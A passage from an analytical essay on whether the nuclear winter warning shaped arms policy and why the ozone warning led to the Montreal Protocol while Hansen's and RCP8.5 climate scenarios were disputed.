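In Foreign Affairs, Sagan used the physics to propose a target for arms control. He estimated that severe cooling begins when about 100 million tonnes of smoke enter the lower atmosphere more or less at once, an amount that a few hundred explosions over cities could produce. Dust from 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level, together with the fires they set, could have a similar effect. He put the threshold "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic ones. He argued that no accident, miscalculation or mad leader could cause a nuclear winter if the world's arsenals together stayed below the threshold, so he called for a cut of more than 90%.

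By his own figures, a 90% cut would not be enough. It would leave about 1,800 warheads, near the top of his threshold range, but he advised governments to assume a threshold below the bottom of that range. Getting under 500 warheads would take a cut of more than 97%.

The physics gives some support to a threshold in smoke. The atmosphere chapter of a US National Research Council study released in December 1984, the National Academies' *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions* (1985), assumes a 6,500-megaton war that puts 180 million tonnes of smoke over the band between 30 and 70 degrees north. That is far more than is needed to block most sunlight. The committee calculated that the smoke could fall to about a quarter of that amount, 40 or 50 million tonnes, before the darkness and cold began to ease rapidly. If so, the danger starts at less than half of Sagan's 100 million tonnes, though it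 increases gradually.

It is much harder to estimate how many warheads would produce that much smoke. With Sagan's 3.3% smoke fraction, burning city centres give off 3,300 tonnes of smoke per square kilometre, so 100 million tonnes requires about 300 square kilometres of fire in each of the 100 cities he had in mind. With the baseline fraction of 1.1%, it requires about 900 square kilometres per city, more than eight times the area of the city of Paris. The same 1,000 warheads could therefore produce more smoke than the threshold or less, depending on a fraction that nobody had measured for a modern city under nuclear attack. The choice of targets matters as much. Sagan's case with 2,250 explosions on military sites assumes no fires, so whatever cooling it produces comes from dust.

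Even if it were known how many explosions would cause nuclear winter, the maximum safe arsenal would also depend on what share of their weapons governments would fire. If they fired half, arsenals could be twice as large as if they fired everything. Sagan assumed full use because he wanted a world in which nuclear winter could not happen whatever leaders did. That assumption is a judgement about how far to trust governments, which the climate model cannot test.

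Critics accepted the danger for the sake of argument but drew other conclusions. *Reason* argued that the United States should aim away from cities, build newer weapons that start fewer fires, and invest in missile defence. Sagan had anticipated much of this. He wrote that small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding might spare the climate, but that an adversary would see them as ideal for a surprise attack. He also noted that even optimists about missile defence expected at least 5% of the missiles to get through. In a full exchange of the 18,000 strategic warheads, that would mean 900 warheads, which is within the range he considered dangerous.

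His replies are good strategic arguments, but they show how much his conclusion depended on such arguments. Whether any government acted on his conclusion is a separate question.

### "Nuclear autumn"

The National Research Council's report was more guarded than the news suggested. Its panel found that a large nuclear war could bring severe darkness, with average light in the northern band below a tenth of normal for about two weeks. But it wrote that the complexity of the processes "precludes detailed quantitative prediction at the present time". On the day the report was released, NBC said the panel had "agreed with Sagan", according to a transcript from the documentary producer Retro Report. Sagan had cited the panel in his support a year earlier, before it had published anything.

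The committee partly agreed with TTAPS about the disputed gaps in the smoke. It said sunlight would heat the smoky air, creating winds that would close many of the gaps over the continents within two days. But in one simulation it cited, thick smoke and dust covered only about 20% of the hemisphere after three days, far less than an instant, even layer would cover.

The committee also explained why three-dimensional climate models, which include winds and oceans, could not yet settle the argument. In 1984 none could fully simulate smoke that heats the air, changes the winds and is then carried along by them, or represent in detail how clouds and rain wash smoke out. One-dimensional models could not simulate winds, but they handled the particles better and ran fast enough for researchers to try many assumptions.

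In 1986 the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from three-dimensional simulations in "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The cooling was much milder when winds could spread the smoke unevenly and the oceans could warm the land. Thompson told CBS that nothing in the simulations led him to think human extinction was a real possibility. CBS contrasted nuclear winter with a "nuclear fall" that would be "severe, but survivable", and "nuclear autumn" became a lasting rival label.

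Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues reassessed their 1983 results in *Climate and Smoke* (1990). They described them as first-order estimates of an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C, and 30 to 35°C in the interior of continents, and judged that later adjustments had largely offset one another. This is a fair description of a rough early calculation, but few readers of *Parade* in 1983 would have realised that the extreme cold applied to the middle of a continent.

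The labels "nuclear winter" and "nuclear autumn" can both mislead. The milder simulations undercut the claim about extinction, but they did not show that everyone outside the target zones would survive. Crops fail with far less cooling than it takes to freeze lakes in July. According to Sagan's sources, a cooling of 12 to 15°C would wipe out US wheat and corn production even if farming were otherwise intact. Michael MacCracken, a physicist whose global models had also given milder results than Sagan's, told Retro Report that a nuclear autumn would still have huge effects on the environment and agriculture. In the same programme, the physicist Frank von Hippel recalled that much of the public concluded it no longer had to worry.

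### The Kuwait oil fires

Nobody could test nuclear winter itself, but the 1991 Gulf War provided a test of a related forecast. Early that year, as war over Kuwait began, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells could rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the wider disruption did not occur. The stratosphere is the dry layer above the weather, where particles can stay for years. Sagan later counted the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

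His opponents could fairly say that he had overestimated how high smoke would rise, which is also critical to the nuclear winter calculation. His error did not refute that calculation, however, because hundreds of separate well fires do not heat the air the way a whole burning city might. Later evidence also shows that smoke can climb far higher than the fire first sends it. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of the 2017 Canadian forest fires, whose smoke absorbed sunlight and rose deep into the stratosphere. Forest smoke also differs from city smoke, so we cannot infer from either case how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere.

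### The science since 2007

Research revived in 2007, when atmospheric scientists at universities and civilian agencies began to model wars between smaller nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) summarises their findings. A regional war would not cause a full nuclear winter but could still cool the planet harmfully. A war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could cause as much cooling as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. Schiff also lists a study by Coupe and colleagues, who revisited the TTAPS question with two modern climate models.

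If the regional results are right, they weaken the idea of a safe arsenal more than the critics of the 1980s did. Sagan's threshold marked the start of a catastrophe on the scale of an Ice Age, but a war just below that threshold could still cause harvests to fail.

Food has therefore become the main concern. Ross describes one study that projected a significant fall in Chinese rice production for a decade after a war between India and Pakistan. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, some recent estimates put deaths in the hundreds of millions or even billions. Such totals depend on every earlier step in the analysis, including the estimated amount of soot, and on how governments would share and trade the remaining food.

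The main critics, who work at the US nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, question whether city fires would put enough soot high in the atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Ross observes that the scientists largely divide by employer, and he argues that the laboratories have an interest in a strong nuclear posture. This interest is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it does not show that their soot estimates are wrong. Many of the civilian researchers hold that their findings count against a first-strike strategy, so they have a stake in the answer too. Ross also reports that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the civilian groups, which makes it harder to identify the assumption they disagree on.

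Congress ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The National Academies disclose in the front matter that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for the review. The committee assessed how well scientists understand each step from the choice of targets, through fires, smoke and climate, to the effects on food and society. It did no modelling of its own.

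The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Researchers know little about how much burnable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much of the smoke is black carbon. Ross writes that the studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether the soot would get there. The most contested number in 2025 was thus a later version of the smoke fraction in Sagan's table.

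Plausible nuclear exchanges today are also far smaller than those in the 1980s studies, according to the National Academies. Their committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile. The two largest are close to the ends of Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The committee did not connect any of the scenarios to an outcome, so a policymaker cannot learn from them whether the 400-warhead war would be climatically safe.

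The National Academies study recommended that research groups run their models on the same sets of assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. At the launch, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisers also asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027, the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

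## Did nuclear winter change nuclear policy?

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, three years after Sagan's article in Parade. It fell by roughly 80%, from about 70,000 warheads at the peak to more than 12,000 at the start of 2026, according to figures from Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, reported in El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026). The remaining stock is still several times Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. Crediting his warning with the cuts requires showing that they would have come later or been smaller without it.

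### Evidence that the warning mattered

Congress reacted quickly. Its committees held at least four sets of hearings between July 1984 and October 1985, and legislators ordered the Department of Defense to study nuclear winter and report back. The department commissioned work from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the National Research Council, according to *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. The hearings show that Congress paid attention. The order was also a decision, though it committed the government only to further study. It is easy to attribute to the prediction of nuclear winter, since Congress would not otherwise have asked for a report on it.

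Some government specialists accepted at least part of the finding. The Pentagon's nuclear experts admitted with chagrin that they had never considered the soot from burning cities. In 1984, Livermore's researchers "qualitatively confirmed the conclusions" of the TTAPS team but listed many uncertainties.

In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre ran an early three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter, and Soviet scientists joined the Washington conference by satellite. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who was prominent in these exchanges, later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, so the finding could reach the Soviet leader through him.

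Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991, gave the most direct testimony. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he called nuclear winter "a great stimulus to us" to act. Scouras, Ice and Proper quote the remark in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, but they doubt it because they see little evidence from the late Cold War that nuclear winter contributed to the Soviet cuts.

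The remark is evidence of what the man who made the decisions believed. But he made it almost thirteen years after signing his first major arms treaty, and by then he was leading an environmental organisation, Green Cross International. He also did not name any decision that would have gone differently.

Historians have mostly dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement. They may have underrated it, since the theory became part of the American debate over deterrence and attracted interest in the Soviet Union. But Soviet citizens had few ways to turn that interest into political pressure. The authorities prosecuted members of the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group that addressed appeals to both superpowers.

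Sagan wanted Americans to press their leaders, and his Parade article included a box inviting readers to write to President Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. However, Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' expectation of nuclear war, as measured in polls, had peaked in 1982. It was already falling when Sagan's article appeared and when 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, in November 1983. These polls do not measure belief in nuclear winter, since a reader could accept everything Sagan wrote about smoke and still think war unlikely. But they are evidence against the idea that the publicity set off a new wave of alarm that forced politicians to act.

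### What the Pentagon did with the finding

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, sent Congress his report in March 1985. He accepted that a nuclear war might affect the climate but stressed how uncertain the science was. He wrote that the possible effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. He saw no need to change policy because he thought it already served that purpose through deterrence and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a national missile defence. The White House science adviser, George Keyworth, called the report "mostly mush", and Congress asked for a fuller one.

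The revised version of March 1986 drew on the physicist Edward Teller, who had dismissed the TTAPS conclusions as speculative. It again proposed missile defence, on the grounds that a shield would destroy enough missiles in flight to prevent a nuclear winter. Reagan had announced the missile defence programme in March 1983, seven months before the Parade article, so nuclear winter cannot have been a reason for it, and the Pentagon was using the finding to justify a decision he had already made.

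Timing also makes it hard to attribute to nuclear winter the 1985 joint statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words in a radio address in April 1982, before the nuclear winter studies were published.

Officials had other advice from J. J. Gertler, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who wrote in January 1985 that nuclear winter had serious implications for American strategy. He recommended keeping nuclear weapons away from cities and forests, relying more on highly accurate small or non-nuclear weapons, and making sure that whoever ordered a strike knew its likely effects on the United States. Gertler was close to the defence establishment, but his paper does not show how many officials agreed with him.

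Scouras and colleagues conclude that nuclear winter has had very little effect on US strategy, if any, and that no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of it. Weapon yields and arsenals have shrunk, which would reduce the smoke from a war, but Scouras and colleagues attribute both changes mainly to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. Malhotra and Jaworek likewise know of no evident effect on policy for using nuclear weapons. The agreement between the two studies makes the conclusion somewhat more credible because they come from organizations with different aims: the Applied Physics Laboratory does research for the US military, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns to reduce nuclear risk. But the studies rely on many of the same documents from the 1980s, and the war plans are secret.

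Malhotra and Jaworek, citing the historian Simone Turchetti, report that NATO played down studies of the catastrophic effects of nuclear war and began excluding such work from its funding after American officials briefed the alliance on the Pentagon's approach. In this case the research probably did change policy, by prompting officials to protect the strategy it called into question.

### Propaganda and belief in Moscow

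The Soviet government accepted nuclear winter immediately and publicly. Scouras and colleagues regard this as mostly propaganda. In late 1983 the state news agency TASS used the finding to condemn "US imperialists", and Soviet commentary attacked the American idea of a limited nuclear war while NATO was preparing to station new missiles in Europe. American scientists criticised the Soviet research as derivative and focused on worst cases. There is no record that the Soviet government questioned its own strategy or stockpile.

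This is good evidence about why Moscow publicised the finding, but weaker evidence about what Soviet leaders believed, because a government can use a claim as propaganda and also think it true. Some of the main sources are American assessments from before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, including one by the CIA from December 1984, so they are little help in judging what he thought.

### Did it contribute to the arms cuts?

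The years after 1985 brought a new Soviet leader, a worsening Soviet economy and the end of the Cold War, any of which could explain the cuts. Scouras and colleagues also list arms control as a cause, but it is less useful as an explanation. If nuclear winter helped to bring about arms control, the two are steps in the same process, not competing explanations.

The terms of the treaties are a better test. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles defined by range, regardless of how much smoke their warheads might cause. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each superpower 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, for a combined total of 12,000, which was six times the top of Sagan's range. Neither treaty restricted attacks on cities. Governments acting mainly on nuclear winter would probably have bargained for different terms.

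Later events also suggest that relations between the great powers have influenced arsenals more than climate science has. Simulations since 2007 have made small nuclear wars look more dangerous, yet Rahman says the global stockpile is about to grow for the first time since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, slightly more than the top of Sagan's range.

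The finding could still have had a smaller influence that no treaty reflects, for instance by helping Gorbachev overrule his generals. Private documents from the time could show this. They would have to be private because both governments used public statements to win over an audience, and they would have to date from the time because people later reinterpret their motives.

| Evidence | What it shows | What the archives would have to contain |
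|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's remark in 2000 | Belief, recalled much later | Politburo minutes or briefing papers in which climate findings change a negotiating position |
| Soviet simulations and public endorsement | Attention; belief is uncertain | Private assessments by the general staff, and war plans from before and after 1983 |
| Congressional hearings and required reports | Attention, and a decision to study the subject | Drafts showing whether the Pentagon considered a change of strategy and why it rejected one |
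| Warhead cuts after 1986 | A decision, but not its cause | Negotiating instructions that give smoke or a climate threshold as a reason for a limit |
| No visible change in US war plans | No known decision about weapons | Targeting guidance that tells planners to count or ignore fires and smoke |

### Why strategists ignored it

One reason for American indifference, according to Scouras and colleagues, is that no state can remove the danger alone. Even if the United States gave up every weapon that could set a city on fire, Russia's arsenal could still cause a nuclear winter. Agreements to spare cities would be hard to verify, and Soviet attempts to exploit American fears in the 1980s make cooperation look less likely.

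The strength of this argument depends on the size of the war. In the National Research Council's scenario, with 180 million tonnes of smoke, conditions began to ease rapidly only once smoke fell to 40 or 50 million tonnes. If each superpower's weapons caused half the smoke and one superpower found a way to fight without causing any, 90 million tonnes would remain, about twice that threshold. In a war that would otherwise produce 80 million tonnes, the same step would leave 40 million and could make a large difference. Scouras and colleagues accept that even limited measures could help in medium-sized wars.

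The argument also doesn't explain why planners would leave smoke out of their calculations. A president considering a strike needs to know how the strike would affect American harvests, whatever Russia does.

The other explanation, which they describe as largely unspoken, concerns bargaining power. Deterrence works only if each side expects the other to retaliate. If Soviet leaders believed that American leaders feared the climatic effects of their own weapons, they might doubt that the United States would use them and take greater risks in a crisis. Each side therefore benefits if only the other is worried about nuclear winter. Gertler had described a version of the danger to the United States in 1985, in which the Soviet Union might attack Western Europe with its stronger conventional forces, betting that fear of nuclear winter would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons.

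The disadvantage of appearing more worried than a rival explains public silence better than it explains unchanged war plans. A government could secretly choose targets away from cities, or set its weapons to explode at heights that start fewer fires, without revealing its worry. The disadvantage also depends on how much more one side fears nuclear winter than the other. If both sides fear it, and each knows the other does, a large war should be less likely, although Scouras and colleagues warn that leaders might then think it safer to start a small one. They call the size of the disadvantage highly uncertain.

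Declassified records give the bargaining explanation some support. Malhotra and Jaworek report that some Pentagon and NATO officials recognised that the finding could significantly affect nuclear strategy, but questioned it or played it down in public. If that was common, official indifference is poor evidence of disbelief, because a government that privately feared nuclear winter would have said much the same in public as one that rejected it.

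Scouras and colleagues do not think either reason justifies ignoring the danger today. They argue that deterrence might fail. They want the United States to fund research on the main scientific uncertainties and on ways to limit climatic damage without weakening deterrence too much.

### The return to official agendas

Nuclear winter faded from politics at the end of the Cold War and returned largely through states without nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria led a series of conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which built on the TTAPS research among other work. The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. The climate finding was one of several arguments for this decision about weapons, but the treaty binds only its members, none of which has a nuclear arsenal. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted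 the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The treaty's scientific advisers recommended a new UN study in 2023, and Ireland and New Zealand took up the proposal. In a committee vote on 1 November 2024, 144 states, including China, supported it. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and the United States abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), an account by a group that campaigned for the study, concludes that the opponents know how destructive their weapons are and want to keep this from the public. But the vote is also consistent with the opponents fearing that showing concern would weaken their threats to use the weapons.

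*Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (UN General Assembly, 2024), the resolution that followed on 24 December, set up an independent panel of 21 experts to examine the effects of nuclear war from the first days to several decades afterwards. The panel may also commission its own studies. Its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, described its progress to a General Assembly committee in October 2025. She said that one working group covers physical effects, including fires and climate, another covers direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and a third covers economic and social consequences (Cetto, 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). The work on fires is the most relevant to the current dispute about soot.

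The panel will have to present its findings to governments that have resisted the subject. In an April speech, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, the UN's head of disarmament said that the aim was not "to be alarmist or to sensationalize" (Nakamitsu, 2026). But after the first meeting in September 2025, Masao Tomonaga, a panel member, doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, had told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His remark does not commit the other members, but it gives opponents an easy objection, because he named the conclusion before the panel had assessed the evidence, and the milder simulations of 1986 had already cast doubt on claims of extinction.

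*The Security of All Peoples* (2026), an article published in NPT News in Review during that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposed that member states invite the panel to brief their next preparatory meeting. It cautioned that science cannot produce consensus where politics has failed. The conference ended without agreement on a substantive outcome.

The UN disarmament office (UNODA) scheduled a panel session in Geneva for 14–18 September 2026, according to its *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. On 3 November, the scientists' organisation Pugwash wrote in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) that the panel's assessment was still under way. The General Assembly is due to consider the final report in 2027.

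## Why did the ozone warning lead to a treaty while climate scenarios were fought over?

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists predicted that common industrial chemicals would destroy it, and in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit those chemicals. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was already warming the planet. Politicians and scientists have argued about climate scenarios ever since.

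The ozone and climate warnings both began as model-based findings. People often attribute their different outcomes to the name "ozone hole", which certainly drew attention. Whether the name also led to the decision in Montreal depends on what governments had done before anyone used it and what the negotiators relied on.

### From a chemical prediction to a "hole"

While studying emissions from NASA rockets in 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. The danger seemed remote because scientists thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, found a large source of chlorine in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators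 and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, radiation breaks them apart and releases the chlorine.

For the next decade, the case against CFCs rested on theory. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told senators that thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and their predictions changed each time scientists refined the models.

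Some governments acted anyway. By the late 1970s the United States had banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential spray cans. In 1977 Congress let regulators control any substance they could reasonably expect to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, without first proving harm. By March 1985 twenty countries had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research but not to cutting CFCs.

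Two months later, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the numbers looked implausible. Their paper contained a simple graph of data from one place and used the phrase "ozone depletion". Farman recalled that it attracted little notice at first.

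Satellites had been passing over the same region for years, but according to Benedick, their computers automatically rejected readings that far below what the models allowed. The filter cannot have hidden the loss for long, because a NASA team had made experimental maps of falling ozone by late 1984. The maps NASA released in the autumn of 1985 showed that the loss covered a whole continent. The team had reduced 140,000 daily measurements to a few bands of colour, and the most vivid ones drew the eye to the middle.

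On 7 November 1985 the *New York Times* printed one of these maps and called the phenomenon an "ozone hole". Some ozone always remains, so the phrase described how the map looked, which depended partly on where NASA's scientists had chosen to end one colour and begin the next. But the map showed real measurements, whereas the paintings of a frozen Earth that accompanied the nuclear winter findings could only illustrate a calculation.

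### Did the name produce the treaty?

The American spray-can ban, the 1977 law and the Vienna Convention all came before the name. The United States had also belonged since 1983 to the Toronto group, a group of countries that wanted international controls. The name therefore cannot have started the process, although it could have sped it up.

The negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of the treaty talks because nobody could yet explain it and existing models had not predicted it. Most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes. If the United States had based its case on the hole and the cause had turned out to be unusual winds, opponents could have used the mistake against the whole treaty. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, found that all the records of the negotiations are consistent with the claim that the delegates did not consider the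 hole.

Some participants remembered it differently. Robert Watson, a NASA chemist who chaired the international scientific assessment, showed delegates pictures of the ozone hole at the start of the talks. One delegate compared the effect to a trial in which the judge strikes out a remark that the jury has already heard. Watson later told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann that the images had made an important impression, especially on the delegates from the European Community, the main opponent of controls.

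These are recollections, like Gorbachev's remark about nuclear winter, and both men had a stake in what they recalled. Watson had shown the pictures himself, and Benedick had chosen the strategy of leaving the ozone hole out. But the two versions are compatible, because a delegation can keep an argument out of its formal case while its members and their opponents still have it in mind. The delegates received the measurements, the map and the name together, so nobody can say how much the name added.

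The ozone warning could also have led to a treaty through public pressure. In February 1987 the American television series *Nova* showed NASA's animated maps to a large audience, and British viewers saw the same programme on 3 September, just before the final talks. Newspaper coverage was modest compared with that of other alarms of the period, such as Chernobyl. Between the discovery of the ozone hole and the signing of the treaty, *New Scientist* published many articles in favour of a strong treaty, but none included an image of the hole. One of its journalists complained that the hole distracted viewers from the better understood danger of CFCs to ozone worldwide.

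The sociologist Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, makes the best argument for the power of the name. He argues that people mostly ignore specialised science, but that ozone loss matched things they already knew from popular culture. They could think of the ozone layer as a shield and of ultraviolet light as rays coming through a break in it, as in a science-fiction film. The danger also felt close because everyone knew what sunburn was. People had no equally simple way to picture climate change.

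Ungar's argument explains attention and belief well, but it doesn't explain the treaty. Governments had to choose which chemicals to restrict, by how much and how soon, and a picture of a broken shield doesn't help with those choices. The picture can also mislead people. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change. The mistake is understandable, since a hole that lets in more sunlight ought to make the planet hotter. But the main cause is the heat that greenhouse gases trap, so people who blame the ozone hole are worried about climate change for a reason that points them to the wrong remedy.

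### What the treaty required, and who could afford it

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. This would have been a strange choice if the terms had been based on the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 before ozone showed any visible effect, and then ozone collapsed. By 1988 chlorine had reached about 3 parts per billion and was still rising. CFC molecules last for decades, so halving emissions would slow the rise without reversing it, and the hole would return every year.

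Governments strengthened the treaty once they had proof. Two weeks after the signing, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced preliminary results that pointed to chlorine as the cause of the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. It also found small but significant ozone losses since 1969 over the populated north, which the models had not predicted. In 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to phase out CFCs, and the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

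Governments made two decisions about ozone, on different grounds. The delegates in Montreal acted on a projection, although they had seen images of worse ozone loss. People who cite the treaty as proof that governments can act on a model are thinking of this decision. The delegates in London acted mainly on measurements, and theirs is the decision people have in mind when they cite the treaty as proof that governments respond only to visible damage.

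Commercial interests help to explain why the first decision was possible. American companies had already found alternatives to CFCs for spray cans. In September 1986, three months before the formal talks opened, an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls. Falkner (2005) examines the argument that business interests that favoured regulation were a key factor in the treaty's success. European producers had more to lose, and their governments listened to them. Benedick recalls that his team came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French chemical company Atochem.

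For many uses of CFCs, such as cleaning electronic circuit boards, the treaty's targets could not be met with the best technology available in 1987. But the targets meant that the market for CFCs would shrink, so companies had a reason to pay for research into alternatives. Within four months, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit. The costs turned out to be much lower than predicted. The negotiators could not have known this, but the experience with spray cans gave them reason to expect it.

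Opposition within the Reagan administration threatened the American position. Late in the talks, some officials argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally reaffirmed his support for strong controls. Benedick had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, because the other side could use any exaggeration against them. He believes environmental groups forgot this lesson when they turned to global warming after the hot summer of 1988.

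### Hansen's three scenarios

Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified on 23 June 1988. He said he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend and not a chance variation. That claim was about measured temperatures, whereas his projections came from a climate model, which his team had run under three scenarios and described in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* the same year.

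In scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions grew at an accelerating pace and no large volcano erupted. In scenario B, emissions growth slowed, so that the warming influence of the gases rose by roughly the same amount each year. In scenario C, governments cut emissions so sharply that the warming influence stopped rising after 2000. Scenarios B and C also included occasional large eruptions, which cool the planet for a year or two. Hansen and his coauthors called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible". But at the hearing, Hansen described scenario A as "business as usual", and a senator who remembered only that phrase would have thought A was the expected course.

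In July 1998, with Congress divided over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, the climatologist Patrick Michaels told a House committee that Hansen's 1988 forecast had failed. He presented scenario A as Hansen's prediction and left out B and C. Under scenario A, the planet should have warmed by 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997, but surface measurements showed only 0.11°C.

Michaels distorted Hansen's work by showing only one of his three projections, scenario A, as if it were his forecast. This also exaggerated the projection's error, because scenario A was the only one without volcanic eruptions, and Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 and cooled the planet for about two years. Hansen later asked in print whether Michaels's presentation came close to scientific fraud. Michaels could answer that Hansen himself had called scenario A "business as usual". That is a fair criticism of Hansen's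 testimony, but it does not excuse hiding the scenario that his team had called the most plausible.

Measured warming has since fallen between scenarios B and C. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) found that scenario B gave roughly one and a half times as much warming over three decades as thermometers recorded. Most of the error came from the emissions rather than the model's physics. Methane and CFCs had accumulated more slowly than in scenario B, and after adjustment for this difference, the model's response to greenhouse gases agreed with observations. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone, so by limiting them the Montreal Protocol helped to make Hansen's projection too high.

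When people act on a warning, the model behind it becomes harder to judge. A critic who compares only the predicted and observed temperatures will count the treaty's success as an error in the model. A fair test means putting the actual emissions into the model and running the comparison again, which a politician with five minutes at a hearing is unlikely to do.

### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

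The same phrase caused more trouble when scientists applied it to RCP8.5, the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers prepared around 2010 so that climate modellers could use the same inputs. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, that greenhouse gases would be trapping by 2100. Some readers mistake it for a rise in temperature. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of this century.

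RCP8.5 assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that it represented roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, meaning that about nine in ten of them had lower emissions. That percentile depends on which scenarios researchers chose to write about, so it is not a probability. Keywan Riahi and colleagues introduced RCP8.5 in a 2011 paper whose title described it as a scenario of "comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions".

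RCP8.5 did not look absurd then. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Real emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. After that they flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two medium pathways.

The label "business as usual" was used for a projection that assumed governments would never adopt any climate policy, but most people would hear it as a forecast of a world that carries on as it is now. These two meanings diverged as governments adopted policies and solar and wind power became cheap, but the label stayed in use. By the time Hausfather (2019) wrote *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts used that scenario, and writers frequently described it as the likely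 result of doing nothing.

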